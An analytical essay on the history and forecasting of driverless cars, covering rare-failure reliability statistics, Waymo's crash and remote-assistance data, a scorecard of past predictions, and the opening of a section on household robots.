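In March 2004 the best robot drove only 7.4 miles through empty desert. Less than four years later, six robots each drove more than 50 miles among other cars. Since engineers had learned to handle traffic that quickly, it seemed plausible that they might handle pedestrians and rain in another few years.

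The teams knew what each race would contain and prepared for it. Boss drove more than 1,800 miles by itself in testing, and its team kept a book of over 250 situations to practise. Urmson and colleagues warned that it was too easy to "teach to the test" and produce a car that passes but cannot cope with a varied world. To reduce this problem, they let people drive around Boss without a script, but said that even this did not guarantee the car would cope.

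The way Boss worked also gave specific reasons to doubt the premise. It counted something as a vehicle only if it had recently moved and was in a lane or a parking lot. A person waiting at the kerb meets neither condition, so Boss would have had no reason to expect that person to step into the road. Lasers and radar can detect a traffic light but not its colour, so Boss would have needed the kind of camera vision that its team had largely avoided. During qualifying it mistook a cloud of dust for a solid obstacle and was stuck for about a minute, which suggested that snow or spray could also cause trouble. An engineer who read the team's paper in 2008 could have seen that some of the missing conditions required new methods, not just more practice with the old ones.

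There were also conditions that nobody had thought to list. Second Thoughts' *The AI Progress Paradox* argues that the difficulties of driving appear in sequence: a car has to stay in its lane before it can go out on real roads and encounter windblown rubbish, and it has to cope with rubbish before it can cover enough miles to encounter fire crews. Its examples include people disabling driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their hoods, and a car driving into wet concrete. This is a good reason to expect delays after a demonstration, but it doesn't show how long they will be. In 2007 people hardly needed this argument to expect delays, because they already knew that driverless cars would have to handle pedestrians and traffic lights.

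The eleven finalists drove at most about 660 miles in total, far too few to estimate how often such cars would fail in daily use. Adding pedestrians, traffic lights and rain to the course would not have changed this.

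## Why rare failures separate a working car from a dependable one

A car's failure rate is its number of failures per mile driven, and the acceptable rate depends on the kind of failure. Most passengers would put up with a two-minute wait if a driverless taxi froze at a junction once every 10,000 miles, but nobody should allow the taxi on the road if it killed someone that often.

Once a car can handle ordinary traffic, many of its remaining failures come from odd events. *Second Thoughts* lists fire hoses, police directing traffic, black ice and balls rolling down the street. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) mentions a case in which another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, and the car dragged the pedestrian. Such events form a "long tail" of many kinds that are each rare but together common. If there are 1,000 kinds and each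 happens once in a million miles, a car meets one of them every 1,000 miles on average. Engineers who teach the car to handle ten of the thousand kinds lower the failure rate by only 1 percent.

### Counting nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A car that fails once in 10 miles gets through 90 percent of its miles without trouble, which is one nine, and a car that fails once in 100 miles gets through 99 percent, which is two nines. Going from one failure in 10 miles to one in a million miles takes five tenfold improvements. If each took two years (an invented figure), all five would take ten years.

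| Year | Miles per failure | Chance of a 5-mile ride without a failure | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 95% | 10,000 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 99.5% | 1,000 |
| 6 | 10,000 | 99.95% | 100 |
| 8 | 100,000 | 99.995% | 10 |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 99.9995% | 1 |

After the second improvement, a passenger on a short ride doesn't notice any later ones. A journalist who tries the car in year 4 will almost certainly have a perfect ride and can truthfully report that it works. But a company whose fleet drives a million miles a week would have a thousand failures every week, and six of the ten years of work would remain.

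*TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulated traffic, where it crashed about once every 240 miles. The paper puts the average human driver at one crash in about 540,000 miles, so the program would need more than three tenfold improvements to match that. Yet a 5-mile trip with the program would have had a 98 percent chance of ending without a crash. The program was given the exact position of everything around it, so a real car with imperfect sensors would probably do worse.

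### When the steps get harder

The ten-year figure assumes that every tenfold improvement takes the same effort. At first the work may go faster, because a few common faults cause most of the failures. Later, engineers may have to fix 900 of 1,000 rare problems to get one more tenfold improvement.

They also have to find those problems. To have a 95 percent chance of encountering an event that happens once in a million miles, a fleet must drive about 3 million miles, or 30 million for an event ten times rarer. The pace can hold only if the fleet grows quickly or simulation supplies the missing events. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, grew quickly enough for a while. Its cars drove about 0.5 million miles without a human driver in 2022, 9 million in 2023 and 40 million in 2024, according to the figures Teoh and colleagues used.

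Fixing one problem can make another worse. MIT's car in the Urban Challenge could have reacted better to slow-moving cars, but only by braking more often for cars that were not there. When a company starts operating in a new city or kind of weather, its cars encounter situations they have never handled, so the failure rate may rise again.

A better method can speed up progress by removing many kinds of failure at once, as neural networks did for speech recognition. But two years per tenfold improvement is an optimistic guess. Dictation errors fell fivefold between 1997 and 2007, and at that pace one tenfold improvement takes 14 years and five take more than 70.

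### How many miles a test needs

Even after a car has become safe enough, its makers have to drive it a long way to prove it. If a car's failure rate per mile is R, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − R)ⁿ. A car that fails once in 100 miles on average therefore has only about a 5 percent chance of driving 300 miles without a failure. So if a car does drive 300 miles without one, we can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails less than once in 100 miles on average.

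For any confidence level C, the required distance is the n for which

(1 − R)ⁿ = 1 − C

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − R) = ln(1 − C). When R is very small, ln(1 − R) is almost exactly −R, so

n = −ln(1 − C) / R

To show with 95 percent confidence that it beats a given average distance between failures, a car must drive about three times that distance without failing, because −ln(1 − C) is about 3 when C = 0.95.

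In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the average on American roads. That average was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died along the way, the required distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

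Injuries and minor crashes need far fewer miles because they happen much more often, which makes R larger. At 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, the required distances are 3.9 million and 1.6 million miles.

Driving those distances would show only that a car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing it is 20 percent better, with an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, would take 11 billion miles for deaths and 161 million for injuries. Larger differences take fewer miles to detect, and by the same formula a car that halves the injury rate would need only 16 million.

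Paddock said in 2016 that even 10 million miles of driving would be too few to draw statistical conclusions about safety (Fortune, 2016). That was right about deaths but too pessimistic about injuries. By 2024, Waymo's researchers had found that its cars' rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles was 80 percent lower than human drivers'.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list, a safety researcher objected that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything known about a car except its mileage. The researcher argued that nobody would build a driverless car without precautions that justify some confidence in it before the road test, so the useful question is how much confidence the driving adds. Good earlier evidence can shorten the test, but the researcher conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove. The formula also treats R as fixed, while companies keep changing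 their software.

### Waymo's crashes and those of human drivers

Waymo publishes data on its mileage and crashes. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports an injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
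| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Someone suffers serious injury or dies | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and raises the benchmark's injury figure because about 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It counts every crash, whoever caused it. Its researchers published the method and benchmarks in three peer-reviewed papers, the latest covering 56.7 million miles.

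Waymo's cars have an injury crash about once in 1.5 million miles, compared with about once in 265,000 miles for the benchmark drivers. That is an 82 percent reduction, which is less than the 90 percent needed to add one nine of reliability.

The reduction varies greatly by type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. It had 7 with pedestrians, compared with a predicted 93. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end crashes, with 88 compared with a predicted 169.

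Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, made their own comparison of driverless cars with human drivers. Companies had to report even scrapes until June 2025, so the researchers read the reports of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22 percent. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, a rate 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same urban areas (95 percent confidence interval, 60 to 75 percent).

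The rates for particular crash types are much less certain. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that figure is based on only two crashes. They had only three crashes with cyclists, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62 percent lower than the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger, newer record is more informative, with 9 cyclist injury crashes compared with a predicted 65.

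*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares kinds of crash instead of crash rates, so it can include companies that do not publish their mileage. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times someone hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal. The pattern also appears when Waymo's cars are excluded, though few crashes remain. This method cannot show whether driverless cars crash less often overall.

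### Objections to the benchmark

In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal", but it concedes in its description of the method that no perfect comparison exists. The choice of benchmark matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that inconsistent police reporting may explain the weaker result. The IIHS figure for human drivers also covers Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where its cars work. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, and the IIHS figure is 1.27.

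Waymo's injury rate is 55 percent lower than that of human drivers even in a comparison deliberately weighted against Waymo. Its overall rate of 0.67 includes every injury anyone alleged, while the 1.49 that IIHS found for human drivers comes from police reports, with no correction for unreported crashes or for location. The exact percentage is uncertain, but a wrong benchmark is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

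Driverless cars are also often empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo. In Jang's data, 28 percent of driverless crashes injured someone, compared with 66 percent of crashes by human drivers, and empty vehicles explained about 42 percent of that gap. But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82 percent, so empty seats cannot explain most of Waymo's advantage.

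The average driver may also be too easy to beat, since the benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. To account for the old cars, Waymo also compared its insurance claims with those of drivers in the newest models. Over 25 million miles, its rate of injury claims was 92 percent lower than the rate for all drivers and 90 percent lower than the rate for drivers in the newest models. Nobody has a good benchmark for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

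All these results describe Waymo within its operating area. Analysts have objected that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The cities in Waymo's comparison get very little snow, and the cars can request remote assistance. IIHS president David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026).

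### What the record can show about deaths

IIHS found no fatal crashes of driverless cars in the federal reports from July 2021 to the end of 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have included about 1.1 fatal crashes, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none. The lack of fatal crashes through 2024 is therefore very weak evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers.

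By June 2026 Waymo had driven almost as far as Kalra and Paddock's threshold of 275 million miles. But that distance counts as proof only if nobody died, and Waymo does not publish deaths separately. The company says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result.

Its other figures allow a rough check, since they imply about three Waymo crashes with a serious injury or a death, though Waymo doesn't count a crash in that category until it gets the police report. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. If all three of Waymo's crashes were fatal, a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have that few about 15 percent of the time. If at most one was fatal, the difference would be statistically significant at the usual 95 percent level. Even then, the human rate may be too high for a fair comparison, because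 Waymo drives on slower streets. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 miles an hour or less, compared with about 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

The large drop in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but the simulation included only crashes that human drivers had, not new kinds that the software might cause. A fleet also shares its software, so even after years of safe driving, one bad update could make many cars fail in the same week.

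### How much of the delay this explains

The Urban Challenge gives a crude baseline for measuring progress. Its two collisions each involved two robots, so counting each robot separately, the finalists had four collisions in at most 660 miles, or one per 165 miles at best. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 collisions, most of them minor, in the 50 million miles to the end of 2024, or one per 134,000 miles. The distance per collision therefore grew about 800-fold, which is nearly three tenfold improvements in seventeen years. Four collisions are far too few for a precise rate, and DARPA's staff prevented at least one more crash, but each tenfold improvement seems to have taken closer to six years than two.

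Rare failures are therefore a large part of the explanation, and the best reason why cars that impressed their passengers stayed in testing for years. But the cars of 2007 also lacked basic abilities. A car that cannot see the colour of a traffic light will have trouble at every set of lights, and engineers had to solve such problems before rare failures mattered.

Public reaction to crashes added delays that nobody could predict from failure rates. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise stopped running cars without human drivers in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues write that these two crashes were enough to shut down the programmes.

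Counting nines also doesn't give a date unless the forecaster knows how long each one takes. Someone who knew in 2007 that three tenfold improvements remained and allowed two years for each would have forecast 2013.

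## Forecasts of driverless cars against the service of 2026

Few people who admired the Urban Challenge in 2007 predicted the year driverless cars would arrive. Over the next decade, Google and the big car companies predicted many dates, and every date in this table has now passed. A robotaxi is a driverless taxi.

| Who and when | What was to happen | By | Kind | Outcome by that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
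| Sergey Brin, Google, 2012 | People can experience a self-driving car | 2017 | Forecast | Trials only |
| Carlos Ghosn, Nissan, 2013 | Several self-driving models are ready to sell | 2020 | Promise | Missed |
| Chris Urmson, Google, 2015 | His son needs no driving licence | 2019 | Target | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2015 | Teslas drive themselves completely | 2017 | Forecast | Missed |
| Ford, 2016 | Robotaxis without steering wheels, in high volume | 2021 | Target | Missed |
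| John Zimmer, Lyft, 2016 | Most Lyft rides are in self-driving cars | 2021 | Forecast | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla crosses the US with nobody touching the controls | 2017 | Target | Missed |
| General Motors, 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in dense cities | 2019 | Promise | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2019 | A million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Promise | Missed |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2025 | 500 Tesla robotaxis in Austin | 2025 | Promise | Missed |

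The forecast by Brin, Google's co-founder, came closest. In September 2012, when California's governor signed a law on testing self-driving cars, Brin said people could "count on one hand" the years before they would experience one, according to Mountain View Voice (2012). He expected Google's employees to try the cars within a year and the public several years after that. By 2017 Google's project, renamed Waymo, was driving selected families around the suburbs of Phoenix, but with an employee at the wheel.

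Brin also expected self-driving cars to be commercially available within a decade. In October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service in those suburbs to the public, with nobody at the wheel, so for taxis he was right two years before his deadline. But he had been talking about working with car makers, and in 2022 nobody could buy a car that would drive itself to any destination its owner chose. The closest was a Mercedes-Benz, on sale in Germany from that May, that drove itself only in slow motorway traffic.

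Urmson had been technical director of the team that built Boss, which won the Urban Challenge, and by 2015 he ran Google's project. When reporters asked him when people could buy such a car, he said he had a 12-year-old son and that "my goal is for him not to need a driver's license" (Fortune (2015)). Californians can get a licence at 16, so his goal implied a date of 2019. It was a target, since he called it a goal, but readers could easily take it for a forecast.

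The same article noted that most car executives thought a commercial self-driving car was a decade or more away. Within about two years, Ford had given a date of 2021 and General Motors a date of 2019, although no company had yet opened a driverless service to the public. Ford stated its date as an intention, while General Motors told investors what it would deliver. Neither company said how many cars it meant by "high-volume" or "at scale". General Motors' subsidiary Cruise began giving the public driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022. Ford's next chief executive, Jim Hackett, conceded in 2019 that the company had expected the cars too early.

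Whether Nissan kept its promise depends on what "autonomous drive" meant. By 2020 the company was selling cars that could steer themselves on motorways while the driver watched the road, and a lenient reader might count those. The forecast by Zimmer, Lyft's president, is much less open to interpretation because he specified a share of rides. In 2021 human drivers still gave nearly all Lyft rides.

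Musk's predicted dates for self-driving Teslas moved back almost as fast as time passed. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in April 2019 he expected a million robotaxis the following year. The date had moved three years later in a little over three years, a slippage rate of about 0.9. The figure is rough because the two events differ, but both forecasts put a self-driving Tesla only one or two years away.

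Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has kept a longer list of executives' forecasts. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) counts twenty, eighteen of which had come due by the end of 2025, and judges that none had come true. He uses a strict definition of self-driving, and bold claims by executives are not a fair sample of what the industry believed. Still, bad luck is an unlikely explanation for eighteen forecasts that were all too optimistic.

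Accidents delayed some companies, but they explain little of this record. Uber took its test cars off public roads for nine months after the fatal crash of March 2018 and sold the project in 2020. General Motors was already four years past its own forecast date when Cruise suspended its driverless service, and it closed Cruise fourteen months later, in December 2024. Musk's two forecast dates in 2017 had also passed before the Uber crash.

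### Ten cities by July 2023

The dates given to the public in 2016 seem to have been bolder than what many insiders believed. Early that year Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. In *Self-driving car bets* (2023) he recalls making about a dozen similar bets because everyone disagreed with him. He says people he talked to in technology companies, universities and the self-driving industry were very sceptical, in the same year that Ford and Zimmer were publicly forecasting 2021. He was writing seven years later, however, and may have been talking to engineers rather than executives.

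Christiano lost. By his account, the first service that might have met the terms was the one in Phoenix in 2022, and he thought service in ten cities was still at least a couple of years away. His dozen lost bets all depended on much the same event, so they count against him more like one wrong forecast than twelve. Someone who bets at even odds should also expect to lose about half the time.

Waymo reached ten cities around the end of February 2026, when it added Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, according to a post on a personal blog, *The Robots Are Driving Now. And It's Getting Real* (tobygeeksout, 2026). Christiano had expected this to take about seven and a half years. It took about ten, a third longer, which is a modest error compared with the others in the table above.

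After losing, he made a new forecast, with a median of about two and a half years for driverless service to reach ten of the fifty largest US cities, which pointed to early 2026. Waymo reached that mark within months of that date, though the exact result depends on whether cities open only to invited riders count.

### Brooks's "no earlier than"

On January 1, 2018, a month after General Motors promised robotaxis for 2019, Brooks published a long list of dated predictions and committed to scoring them every year until 2050. In his labels, "NET 2021" means that something will happen no earlier than 2021, "BY 2031" means that it will happen by then, and "NIML" means not in his lifetime, which he defined as not before 2050. His main predictions about driverless cars are below.

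| Entry (shortened) | Date |
|---|---|
| A freeway lane reserved for driverless cars | NET 2021 |
| A driverless taxi service in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | NET 2021 |
| Driverless parcel delivery in a small part of a major city | NET 2023 |
| A profitable garage where cars park themselves | NET 2023 |
| A reserved lane where cars communicate and drive fast and close together | NET 2024 |
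| Taxi services over larger areas in ten major US cities, using cars that people drive at other times | NET 2025 |
| Such services in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 |
| A driverless taxi service that picks up and drops off anywhere, even within a limited area | NET 2032 |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Cambridgeport and Greenwich Village | NET 2035 |
| A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable district | NET 2027, BY 2031 |
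| Most US cities do so in most of their downtown | NET 2045 |

A "no earlier than" (NET) forecast is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks's forecast of a freeway lane for driverless cars would therefore remain correct if nobody ever built one. Someone who wrote "NET 2100" beside every new technology would score very well but tell readers nothing. Brooks's dates were more useful because they contradicted what large companies were saying at the time. For a limited taxi service, Brooks's date of 2021 was a better guide than General Motors' 2019.

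Only one of these entries has a latest date, the ban on human drivers by 2031. Brooks reasoned that driverless cars could coordinate if no people were driving among them. Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, says that this forecast is "in grave danger" because no city, except perhaps Singapore, has considered the idea. So he was probably too optimistic about this deadline as well.

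In mid-2026 he also marked the fifty-city entry correct early. He argued that Waymo would double from five cities to ten in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. But Waymo had already reached ten cities months earlier and was preparing to open more. It now has fifteen, so it would have to grow a little more than threefold by the end of 2027, which is still very unlikely. San Jose and some suburbs of Phoenix are also among the hundred biggest cities, and counting them separately would raise Waymo's total, but not to fifty.

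### How many cities and how many cars

Counts of Waymo's cities published in 2026 seem to contradict one another. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) gave fifteen in mid-August. Compton's *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (2026) gave fourteen on September 2, even though Waymo had just opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa.

The totals probably differ because one article counted places where Waymo's cars drove without anyone at the wheel and the other counted places where people could ride. Holt (2026), in *Waymo will soon go fully autonomous in four more cities*, reported in July that Waymo would remove its human supervisors in San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver. Waymo already carried passengers in eleven cities, the ten it served in early March plus Nashville. Adding all four gives fifteen, and adding only the three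 that had opened to riders by September gives fourteen. Las Vegas then became the fifteenth city with a passenger service.

A driverless service can be called "open" when it carries only people from a waiting list, as Waymo's usually does at first, or when anyone can ride. In Dallas, Waymo carried nearly 150,000 people from its waiting list from February before letting anyone download the app and order a ride on August 4, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Waymo announced that San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa opened to everyone on October 14. A bet on "ten cities where any member of the public can get a ride" would therefore have been won months later than a bet on ten cities with passengers.

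Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that by November Waymo was running driverless rides in fifteen metropolitan areas. "Metropolitan area" is more accurate than "city" because the San Francisco service alone stretches down to San Jose, but the cars don't necessarily go everywhere in each area.

Waymo's fleet was about 4,000 cars in October 2026, and the company planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year and 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) takes these figures from the news site Semafor, which cited unnamed people familiar with the plans. Brooks's January scorecard repeats an estimate of 1,836 cars for August 2025, so the fleet grew about 2.2-fold in the following fourteen months. It would have to grow fivefold in the next fourteen to meet the 2027 target.

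Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, writes that Waymo is "licensed to operate about 4,000 vehicles in [San Francisco]". That figure is almost certainly the size of Waymo's national fleet. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that Waymo recalled 4,000 robotaxis in 2026 over faults that had appeared in both Phoenix and the San Francisco area. The estimate for August 2025 was 800 cars in San Francisco, and Guillaud (2026), in *Avec les manutentionnaires de robotaxis*, put the number at about a thousand a year later. A permit could cover more cars than a company runs, but Waymo runs far fewer than 4,000 in San Francisco.

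Brooks is right that the scale is small. He estimates that 26,000 cars would be 0.01 percent of all the cars in the country, so even 20,000 robotaxis would be less than that. But each robotaxi is used much more than a family car. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. That was the state's busiest month so far, with 50 percent more rides than in September 2025. Waymo provides more than half a million paid rides a week nationwide. This is a dependable service for many people, though far from the widespread use that Zimmer forecast.

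No other American service is close. Zoox, which Amazon owns, runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the start of 2026 its rides were free but limited to people it had approved, and in mid-2026 Brooks wrote that the service was still not really available to the public. Tesla began its service in Austin in 2025 with about thirty cars and an employee in the front passenger seat. Musk's figure of 500 cars was later replaced by a plan to double the fleet to about sixty. According to Brooks, Tesla's robotaxis in mid-2026 still had a person inside or in a car following behind.

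Competition is stronger in China, where Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 fully driverless rides a week by October 2025, and Pony.ai and WeRide also ran services without anyone at the wheel. Most of the forecasts above concerned American companies or cities, so these services do not make any of them correct.

### Off the freeway again

Waymo offered the public rides on city streets for five years before it offered them on freeways, in November 2025. People had expected driverless cars to come first to freeways, which have no pedestrians or crossroads.

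It has since had to stop twice. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway rides after its cars had driven into closed construction zones, thirteen times by Roads & Bridges' count. Freeway rides returned gradually from July 29, starting in Phoenix (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026). The pause may have reduced ridership. By Hubbard's figures, rides in California fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, then rose to 357,000 in September, though he cannot show that the freeways caused the change.

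On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways from November 11, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said there had been no injuries or collisions on Highway 101, and it suspended freeway rides in its other markets. It was still off the freeways on November 30, according to Planetizen's *Waymos are off of highways — again. But why?* (2026).

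Most forecasts assume that the area where driverless cars operate will only grow. In 2026, people could ride driverless taxis on California's freeways in September but no longer could in December, so a 2024 forecast that they would be doing so by the end of 2026 would have looked correct in September and then turned out wrong. Weather may cause similar reversals. Brooks noted in January that Waymo had made no promises about cities with heavy snow. Waymo has since opened in Denver, where this will be its first winter with passengers.

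### One stop for help every 200 miles

Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel, but Brooks distinguishes three groups of people who help them. Customer agents talk to passengers. Remote staff look through the car's cameras and give it instructions, such as to ignore a traffic light that has lost power or to turn left instead of right. Gig workers find jobs through an app called Honk and get around $20 for tasks such as closing a door a passenger left open.

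The role of the remote staff matters most in judging whether the cars are "driverless". They answer a question or mark where the car should go, and its software does the driving. Brooks describes meeting an empty Waymo on the steep street outside his house. It tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck with a nine-foot load sticking out, and each time he blocked it by walking towards it. After a pause it turned round and left, and he inferred that somebody had finally told it to.

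In January 2026 Brooks wrote that robotaxis were believed to need help from remote staff every few miles. That was roughly true of Cruise. Guillaud, citing The New York Times, reports that Cruise had 1.5 remote workers per car, who stepped in every 2 to 5 kilometres. Brooks's claim does not fit the figures that Waymo has since reported to California's regulator. In the third quarter of 2026 its cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the state over 33.3 million miles and 4.08 million rides, or one stop every 206 miles and about 4 per 100 rides. The count might leave out questions that staff answer while the car is moving, so the true rate of human help could be higher.

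Passengers see fewer of these stops than the second figure suggests, because the cars drove 47.9 percent of their miles with no rider aboard. The average ride was 4.25 miles. If stops are equally likely on every mile, a passenger has about a 2 percent chance of one:

4.25 × 4.9 / 1,000 = 0.021

Remote help also takes little labour on average. Suppose, for illustration, that each stop takes a worker three minutes and the cars average 15 miles an hour. The staff would then have spent about 8,100 hours helping cars that drove for 2.2 million hours, or one hour of help for every 270 hours of driving. A company also has to pay staff to wait for requests, but it would still need far fewer of them than drivers.

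Remote staff can be overwhelmed when many cars need help at once. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary Waymos blocked junctions, and the company suspended the service. Human drivers would have coped because each could use their own judgement, but the robotaxis were all waiting on the same small group of people. Waymo then changed the software so that the cars would need less confirmation. California has adopted standards for remote staff, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

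### Whether remote help counts as driverless

Brooks says that companies promised cars that would drive themselves and delivered something else, even if people like it. He does not count a car as driverless if it sometimes needs a person. This definition affects how he scores his own forecasts. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he had forecast for no earlier than 2032, eight years ahead of that date. He had just added a scoring category, "hemming and hawing", for events that seem to have happened but only with human help that the companies play down.

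He used the phrase "truly driverless" in the entry about freeway lanes in his 2018 list, which counts against the natural suspicion that he later changed the definition to save the forecast. Many of the promises of those years also gave no hint of a control room. Remote staff cost money, and cheap rides were a large part of what the companies promised.

Remote help had been discussed publicly since at least 2008, when the builders of Boss suggested it. California's rules for testing cars with nobody inside, approved in February 2018, required a link to a remote operator. In 2021 SAE International, the engineering body whose levels of automation the industry uses, described remote assistance as advice to a vehicle "in driverless operation". Brooks argues that remote help falls short of level 4, at which a car needs no one to take over within its operating area. Under SAE's definition, however,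 a car that receives remote help can still meet level 4, as long as the person only advises and the car does the driving.

The forecasts can be scored both ways.

| Forecast | Nobody in the car, remote help allowed | No human help at all |
|---|---|---|
| Brin: commercially available by 2022 | Right for taxis | Wrong |
| Christiano: ten cities by July 2023 | Wrong by under three years | Wrong, and still not met |
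| Brooks: limited taxi service, NET 2021 | Wrong by under three months, if Phoenix's suburbs count | Right |
| Brooks: ten cities, NET 2025 | Right | Right |
| Brooks: fifty cities, NET 2028 | Almost certainly right | Almost certainly right |
| Brooks: pick-up and drop-off anywhere, NET 2032 | Wrong by about eight years | Still open |
| Urmson, Ford, Zimmer, General Motors and Musk | Wrong | Wrong |

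The executives' forecasts fail under either definition, because the kind of service they described did not exist by the dates they gave, with or without remote staff. The choice of definition matters mainly for Brin and for two of Brooks's entries, which were too pessimistic under the looser one. If "self-driving car" means a car that a family can buy and send anywhere, as many people understood it in the 2010s, Brin was wrong too.

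Brooks has not used the same definition throughout. When he scored the fifty-city entry in 2026, he counted services with remote operators because the world had "changed out from under me". This made the test harder for him, but he still passed. If he also counted such services for the 2032 entry, he would have to explain why San Francisco does not qualify.

Brooks has a better argument in the wording of his 2032 entry, which specifies arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points and doesn't mention remote help. Waymo chooses where to collect its passengers, and Brooks complains that it rarely leaves him right at his house. On one ride it dropped him somewhere else even after he had spent more than twenty minutes on the phone with customer support. A human taxi driver would have taken him to his door. On that reading his forecast has not yet failed, though it now depends on the last few yards of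 the trip.

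## Forecasts of robots in the home

A robotaxi does one job, while a general household robot would handle many chores with the same body and take on new ones without new hardware. Forecasters have used the word "robot" both for this kind of machine and for single-purpose machines, whose makers can design every part for one chore. People have bought tens of millions of robot vacuum cleaners, but no dependable general household robot has gone on sale yet.

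### From the RAND panel to the robots of the 1980s

In 1964 Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, a survey of experts for the research organisation RAND. The experts answered separately, saw a summary of everyone's answers and could then revise their own. Their median forecast was that robots would be widely used to collect refuse, inspect sewers and serve "as household slaves" by the late 1980s.

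This forecast is hard to score because it combines three jobs. Towns did start inspecting sewers with small camera-carrying crawlers steered by someone above ground, so a lenient reader might give the panel partial credit. The household part was wrong and is now almost forty years overdue.

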